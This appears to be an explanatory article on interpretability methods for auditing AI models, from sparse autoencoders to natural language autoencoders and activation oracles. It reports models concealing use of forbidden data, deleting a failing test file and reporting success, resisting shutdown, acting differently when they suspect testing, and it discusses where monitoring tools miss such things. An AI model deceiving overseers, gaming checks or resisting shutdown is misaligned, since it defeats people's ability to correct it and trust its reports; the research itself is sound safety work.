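In the second case, Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. An overly broad search returned the answer by accident. The model submitted it without saying where it came from, and widened the margin of error so that the answer wouldn't look suspicious. It wrote this plan down, saying the range should be "tight but not implausibly tight".

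Here the written reasoning had already revealed the cover-up. The latents helped more in working out when the misconduct began. No worrying latent fired while the model was writing the search, but latents for cheating and privileged information fired strongly once the answer appeared. Anthropic infers that the search was an accident. That is plausible, but Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion if the model had planned to cheat and no latent represented planned cheating.

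### How often the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it. To measure it in Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an activation verbalizer, a language model it had trained to describe activations in words, rather than SAE latents. After removing audits that openly mentioned testing, it applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's replies:

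| Sign of evaluation awareness | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| Present, usually only in the activations | 7.6% |

As a check, Anthropic did the same for about 2,700 replies that the model gave its staff during real coding work. It found unspoken awareness of being tested in seven of them, or 0.3%. Anthropic accepts that the verbalizer might give false readings more often in the audits, which involved more dramatic situations.

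Anthropic compared three measures of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5: probes, an NLA, and the model's own answer when asked how likely the conversation was to be a test. All three gave higher scores to more suspicious situations, but they correlated only weakly with each other. They may measure different kinds of awareness, or some may be inaccurate. The model's written reasoning alone would have given a much lower estimate, because the model often didn't mention its suspicion there.

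To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, Anthropic suppresses that awareness and repeats the audit. If the model behaved well only because it suspected a test, it should then behave worse. These experiments go back at least to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*.

For Mythos Preview, the researchers computed three directions by subtracting activations on contrasting prompts. The directions represent recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The researchers subtracted each direction from the activations in every layer. As a control, they did the same with directions unrelated to safety, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

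Suppressing the awareness directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Helping people with harmful requests increased the most, while following harmful instructions from a system prompt and deceiving users increased less. The effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the steered model still misbehaved less often than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6. The random directions had smaller effects or no statistically significant effects.

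This is reassuring about deception, as long as the three directions captured most of the model's awareness of being tested. If the model also represented the test in some other way, suppressing these directions would have left that representation intact, and its good behaviour would be weaker evidence against deception than it seems.

Later results were less clear. Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.7 increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's report. Anthropic said it hadn't fully resolved the finding before release and that more work was needed.

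The researchers steered Mythos 5 at a tenth of the strength they had used for Mythos Preview, so the effect sizes aren't comparable. Suppressing the direction for behaving differently when observed again increased misaligned behaviour, but some of the five control directions had effects of similar size. So the steering may have changed behaviour partly by disturbing the model rather than by removing its suspicion that it was being tested. It also reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, which the controls didn't do consistently.

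Aranguri and Bloom, researchers outside Anthropic, reported another problem. One of the directions Anthropic uses, which contrasts a test with a conversation, may also make a model friendlier and more conversational. Anthropic confirmed this in some of its own experiments.

### The missing latent for graders

The clearest known failure of an SAE in these audits came from a training task. Anthropic told Mythos Preview to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. (A test is a short piece of code that checks whether a program works.) The model's solution made the five tests pass but caused another test, which had passed before, to fail.

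Instead of fixing it, the model deleted the file that contained it. It argued that deleting the file didn't break the rule against modifying test files, and that nobody needed such an outdated file. It then reported that all five tests passed, without mentioning the deletion.

An SAE latent for knowingly breaking rules fired as the model deleted the file. Other latents indicated that the model represented the deletion as possibly illegal or harmful. None indicated that the model was thinking about how someone would grade its work.

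By contrast, the activation verbalizer's descriptions included "grading will check this" and a worry about losing marks for deleting tests. Descriptions like these appeared on about 10% of the tokens in the transcript, though the model's text contained no mention of grading.

Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer because its outputs mentioned grading so often. It suspected that the SAE had missed something, and that the dictionary might have been too small to include the relevant latent. If so, this is the coverage problem that Templeton and colleagues found with rare concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, here affecting a concept that matters for safety.

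The verbalizer's reference to grading might instead have come from the task instructions, which said that most of the model's reward would come from making the failing tests pass. In that case, the idea of grading may have played no part in the decision to delete the file. Anthropic didn't test whether awareness of the grader affected what the model did, and it warns that the verbalizer can make up details.

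An overseer could have discovered the deletion without an SAE, because the file was missing. But an overseer who used only the SAE to look for awareness of graders would have found none. Anthropic noticed the gap only because a second method, the verbalizer, gave a different result. If the verbalizer had also found none, the model would have appeared to break a rule without any thought of being graded.

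Anthropic studied the question again in another version of Mythos 5. It sampled 50 random tokens from each of a set of coding transcripts from training and looked for descriptions in which the model was aware of a grader. Most of the cases it found were harmless, but in some the model seemed to be choosing its actions to satisfy the grader. Almost all of these came from tasks that Anthropic had already judged to be at high risk of such behaviour. Both kinds of awareness increased during training on these tasks. A monitor given only the written reasoning flagged far fewer cases.

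Linear probes broadly supported these results. Anthropic also tried to measure awareness of a grader with SAEs and couldn't. It suggests that the SAEs lacked the relevant latents or that its way of interpreting latents was inadequate, perhaps because this awareness is made up of several simpler concepts. Training an SAE on more relevant text might help, but perhaps not if the awareness depends on how the simpler concepts relate, as a lie depends on a mismatch between what someone believes and what they assert.

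This time Anthropic ran a causal test by suppressing three directions for grader awareness in the high-risk coding tasks. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, praise its own conduct or announce that it was following instructions. It also earned less reward for its behaviour. The researchers saw no severe increase in misconduct, and the content of the model's solutions stayed largely the same.

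So awareness of the grader affected the model, but mainly in superficial ways. Anthropic found little of this awareness in transcripts from its staff's real use. When it rewrote some training tasks to look more like real use, the model's habits became less common even though its awareness of the grader fell only modestly. Something else about the tasks must also have encouraged those habits.

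## Other ways of reading a model's internals

An SAE can report only what its dictionary contains, which may be why Anthropic's found no sign of a grader in a transcript where another tool found many. Researchers have tried to get round this limit by having language models describe activations in words, by splitting up a model's weights instead of its activations, and by training models that are easier to read in the first place. Only the methods that produce text have reached frontier models:

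| Method | Does it need concepts to be directions? | Largest model so far |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | No | Claude Mythos 5 |
| Activation oracle | No | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Parameter decomposition | No, but it assumes that mechanisms add up in the weights | GPT-2 Small, as of late 2025 |
| Weight-sparse training | No, but it tries to give each concept its own few units | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |

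### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the SAE's list of latents with a few short paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study:

- The **activation verbalizer** receives one activation and writes a description of it. The researchers insert the activation into a fixed prompt, at a point where the model would normally receive the vector for a token.
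- The **activation reconstructor** reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. It keeps just the layers up to the one the activation came from.

Training minimizes the average of ‖**x** − **x̂**‖², the same squared error as in an SAE's loss. An NLA has to encode the activation in fewer than 500 tokens of text, whereas an SAE has to use few latents. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1, so the description only has to convey its direction.

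Training can't start from two plain copies of the model, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore give both copies a warm start, using summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. It reads snippets of text and describes what a model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the pair typically explains 30 to 40% of the variance.

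Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. By the end of training, the NLAs explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the warm start. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs gradually began producing garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

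An NLA needs no dictionary, and nobody has to name its latents. Since the verbalizer is a full language model, it might also read information that the target model doesn't store as directions. But the squared error gives the most weight to whatever makes up most of a typical activation, so an NLA could miss a rare concept for much the same reason an SAE does. And because the verbalizer is itself a black box, nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which words, or whether the verbalizer inferred something that the activation doesn't contain.

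NLAs also take a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every activation in a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually sample 50 tokens from a transcript instead, which can miss things. In a test that tempts Claude Opus 4.6 to commit blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the NLA detected this suspicion less often than a grader who read the text.

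### What the descriptions have helped people find

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one prompt that mentioned vodka, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, long before the reply began. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. They then suspected the training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. It is hard to think of a question they could have asked in advance that would have led them to these examples.

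Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description suggested that the model was already planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead.

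The main benchmark was an audit of the original hidden-objective model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits the biases of reward models. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if its report established that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon. Finding individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, wasn't enough. Neither the NLA nor the SAE had been trained on the documents that taught the model about the biases.

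According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but no access to the model's training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of audits. Without an NLA they succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any condition. They had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the habits. When the agents could search only the first stage of the training data, they found the incriminating documents almost immediately, and an NLA didn't improve their results.

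A 13% success rate is more useful if audits are easy to repeat. Seventeen independent audits would have a 91% chance of at least one success, though someone would still have to recognise which report was right.

The result also depended on the choice of layer, which an ordinary auditor couldn't make so easily. The team trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the habits but not the reward model. The team also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because it thought the old rules undervalued it. The change seems fair, but it would mainly help the agents that had an NLA.

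### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that reconstruction only tests whether a description contains enough information to identify the activation, not whether the description is true. Suppose a verbalizer writes "cats" whenever the text is about dogs and "dogs" whenever it is about cats. If the reconstructor has learned the same swap, it will rebuild every activation perfectly even though every description is false.

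*How robust are natural language autoencoders* comes close to building such a system. The researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. For one, they used the normal warm start. For the other, they told Claude to write false summaries:

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
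| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although more than 99% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA's claims less plausible, but it did remove useless material. For example, when Claude ended every summary by demanding the destruction of Carthage, the verbalizer dropped the demand within 100 steps.

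Part of the explanation may be that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. In a side experiment, an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the end of the text explained 67% of the variance. The other paragraphs can therefore contain a lot of made-up content without affecting the score much.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Someone who read only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. Yet the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in those descriptions. In one case, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the NLA gave three wrong names. The 75% figure may overstate the problem, because an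 accurate description of what the model expects next could count as unsupported.

Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models and found that false claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs. The difference may come from the models or from how each team counted, but neither team found fewer false claims as reconstruction improved.

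Training can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining two point in opposite directions, so their average is zero. Whatever single direction the reconstructor guesses, its average squared error is 2, the same as with no description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, so that "horizontal" helps it choose between the candidates. This limited the growth in false claims, but the reward still doesn't measure whether a claim is true.

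For an overseer, the hardest case is choosing between two descriptions that differ in only one important detail. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used an NLA's own reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. It ranked the right description above one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with a single false claim, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 such pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 73%, so the reconstructor may have done no better than chance.

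Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reached a similar result by changing one specific claim at a time in an NLA's descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the changes clearly worsened the reconstruction. In a control, though, the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true figure would still be only about 7%.

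A verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code in which ordinary words carry hidden meanings, as Dingeto's small artificial models did in every standard run. So far, the released NLAs seem to use words with roughly their normal meanings, though they get the details wrong. Paraphrasing the Claude NLAs' descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction, and Denamganaï's rewrites also had little effect.

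NLAs are more useful for identifying themes than details. In the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about people and things and 24% of claims about specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens. They recommend looking for repeated themes and confirming them with another method.

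All these checks compare descriptions with the text the model has read. But overseers want to know about the model's own thoughts, which they can't check this way. The NLA for Opus 4.6 indicated that the model suspected it was being tested in 16% of transcripts from a destructive-coding evaluation, although the model never said so. The figure was under 1% for ordinary conversations with users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that making prompts more realistic tended to lower these readings, and that steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness moved them in the expected direction.

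Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state is changing in these experiments, but doubt that it must be a belief about being tested. A state that represented how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. The steering results fit this explanation less well, though the steering direction could also partly represent artificiality. The distinction matters a great deal to anyone claiming that a model behaved well because it knew it was being watched, though it may not matter much to an overseer comparing two evaluations.

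### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle also takes activations and produces text, but researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used about a million training examples of three kinds: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and tasks that involved predicting the words before or after the text the activations came from. A false answer counts as an error during training, whereas a false claim in an NLA's description does not.

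The researchers then tested the oracles on models that Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues had trained to keep secrets. In one test, the models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It had never trained on activations from models with secrets, so it had learned something more general than its training tasks. On two of the three kinds of secret tested, oracles did at least as well as the best method that used only the model's inputs and outputs.

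But known answers exist only for simple questions. Nobody can label an activation with what a model secretly intends, so an overseer who asks about intentions is relying on the oracle to generalize from simple questions. An oracle asked whether a model is hiding something can also guess a plausible answer from the question alone, whereas an NLA receives no such hint. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess when they should express uncertainty.

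*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that publicly released oracles gave vague answers and invented details when pressed. Some of their successes may have come from recovering and paraphrasing nearby text, since most of their training was predicting nearby words. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that about half of their free-text answers were too generic to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from training on the model's own writing and on questions that nearby text doesn't answer.

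An oracle can also fail to report something it has received. In *When activation oracles learn not to read*, fine-tuned oracles developed blind spots for the concepts they had trained on. A linear probe could still find the concept inside the oracle, and switching off some of its later layers restored the answer. The failing oracles were usually confident. So if an oracle doesn't mention deception, the activation might still contain it.

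The same worry applies to NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model with a backdoor might be unable to put its trigger into words even if simpler tools could detect it. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues examined which representations a model can verbalize. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a more limited method that turns the text of a candidate concept into a direction and checks how well the activation matches it compared with rival concepts. This leaves less room for made-up explanations, but it again requires linear structure and candidate concepts to test.

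### Predicting what a model will do

A correct explanation of why a model did something should help people predict what it would do under slightly different conditions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this with behaviour that nobody had deliberately planted in a model. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. It made the mistake only once in 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which showed that the original names had misled it.

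They then gave an AI agent the original transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would substantially change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of the three tools improved the predictions for either model tested, and the result held with agents from three companies. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

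The tools changed the agents' answers, but the helpful and misleading changes cancelled out. NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. An auditor who already has the transcript may therefore learn little from a list of what the model was representing. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) also found that reconstructing activations better doesn't necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour better.

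NLAs did help in tests of hidden objectives, but this test didn't examine those. A model may misread a line of code without a secret reason, and the transcript contained most of the clues. But most problems developers investigate are probably of this ordinary kind.

### Taking the weights apart

SAEs, NLAs and oracles all describe what a model holds at one moment. Parameter decomposition, which Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in early 2025, describes the machinery instead. It writes the model's weights **W** as a sum of components:

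**W** = **P**₁ + **P**₂ + … + **P**ₙ

The method trains components to add up to the original weights, to each be as simple as possible, and to rarely be needed all at once. To test the last requirement, it runs the model with only the components that seem to matter for a given input and checks that the model's output stays the same. In toy models with known mechanisms, the method recovered features from superposition and found mechanisms spread over more than one layer.

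A component can act on a whole circle or plane, so researchers don't have to split the days of the week into separate directions. The method also addresses a problem that no activation tool can solve. A backdoor leaves no trace in activations until its trigger appears, but its weights are always present and must end up in some component. That component is still hard to find, because researchers mostly learn what a component does by running the model on inputs that use it.

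The main obstacle is model size. By late 2025, researchers had extended the method to GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as a trillion-parameter model. Even if the method worked on a large model, researchers would still have to name the components it found.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a simple task and studied what was left. One task was to end quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double ones. An attention head then copied the type to the end of the text, where the model had to produce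 the closing mark.

These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. But a weight-sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary model of the same ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits simpler and the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues hadn't scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. The method also works only on models trained with sparse weights, though the researchers have begun trying to connect sparse models to existing ordinary ones.

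Dingeto proposes a much less demanding change to training. Small linear classifiers predict chosen facts from the model's activations, and the model learns to keep those facts readable. In Pythia-160M, a separate probe could then identify 64 chosen words with an AUROC of at least 0.97, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the extra training. Any drop in prediction quality was too small to distinguish from zero. This method creates linear structure rather than relying on it already being there, but only for facts that a developer has chosen and can label. Because the model is trained for readability, it might also learn to keep a chosen fact readable while basing its decisions on something else.

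### Useful now or understood in full

These methods have sharpened a disagreement about the goals of interpretability research. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers should start from a real safety problem, choose a task that measures progress on it, and try simple methods before complicated ones. After the SAE results on harmful requests, they no longer trust a method just because it seems to reveal a model's structure.

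In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda described a model that interfered with an attempt to shut it down while it was solving maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. His team read its written reasoning and found that it had interpreted its task as finishing the problems first. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more, it stopped resisting. These simple methods answered the question, so the team ended the project. Nanda describes his change of mind as moving from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

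Gao argued the opposing case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He wants to fully understand how networks work, and he thinks the field has made steady progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. In his view, understanding matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model could be either honest or scheming. He also expects deep understanding to carry over to stronger systems, whereas a technique that happens to work on current models might stop working without anyone knowing why.

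NLAs are useful in some audits but don't reveal a mechanism, so they don't fit neatly on either side. A commenter on *I sort of think of activation oracles as "chain of thought monitoring, but for activations"* points out that simple methods, such as writing the start of a model's answer for it, mostly beat activation oracles in audits. Anyone who still prefers oracles has to rely on conceptual arguments, which pragmatists want to avoid.

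The pragmatic position is stronger for decisions that companies have to make soon, because nobody has reverse-engineered a model close to the size of the ones they release. But its measurements can be misleading. An NLA can score well on practical tasks even when most of the specific claims in its descriptions are false, and researchers discovered this only by checking whether the descriptions were true. Nanda's shutdown example also depended on readable reasoning, which OpenAI has already found harder to monitor in Astra.

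Pragmatists would have good reason to change their minds if researchers used a model's weights to predict a dangerous failure that no one had yet seen and that probes and ordinary tests had missed. They would also have good reason if weight-sparse models came to need much less compute, or if probes and chain-of-thought monitoring failed without warning on several new models in a row.

Gao's side would have to reconsider if simple tools kept working on each new generation of models, including on unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. Its case would also weaken if circuits became too large to follow as sparse models grew, or if explanations based on those circuits kept failing on new inputs. Blind audits could test both positions. One team would try to reverse-engineer the suspicious behaviour, and another would use prompts and probes. Both would have the same time and compute, and they would repeat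 the test on increasingly capable models. If the first team did worse on small models but narrowed the gap as the models grew, Gao would have the better argument.
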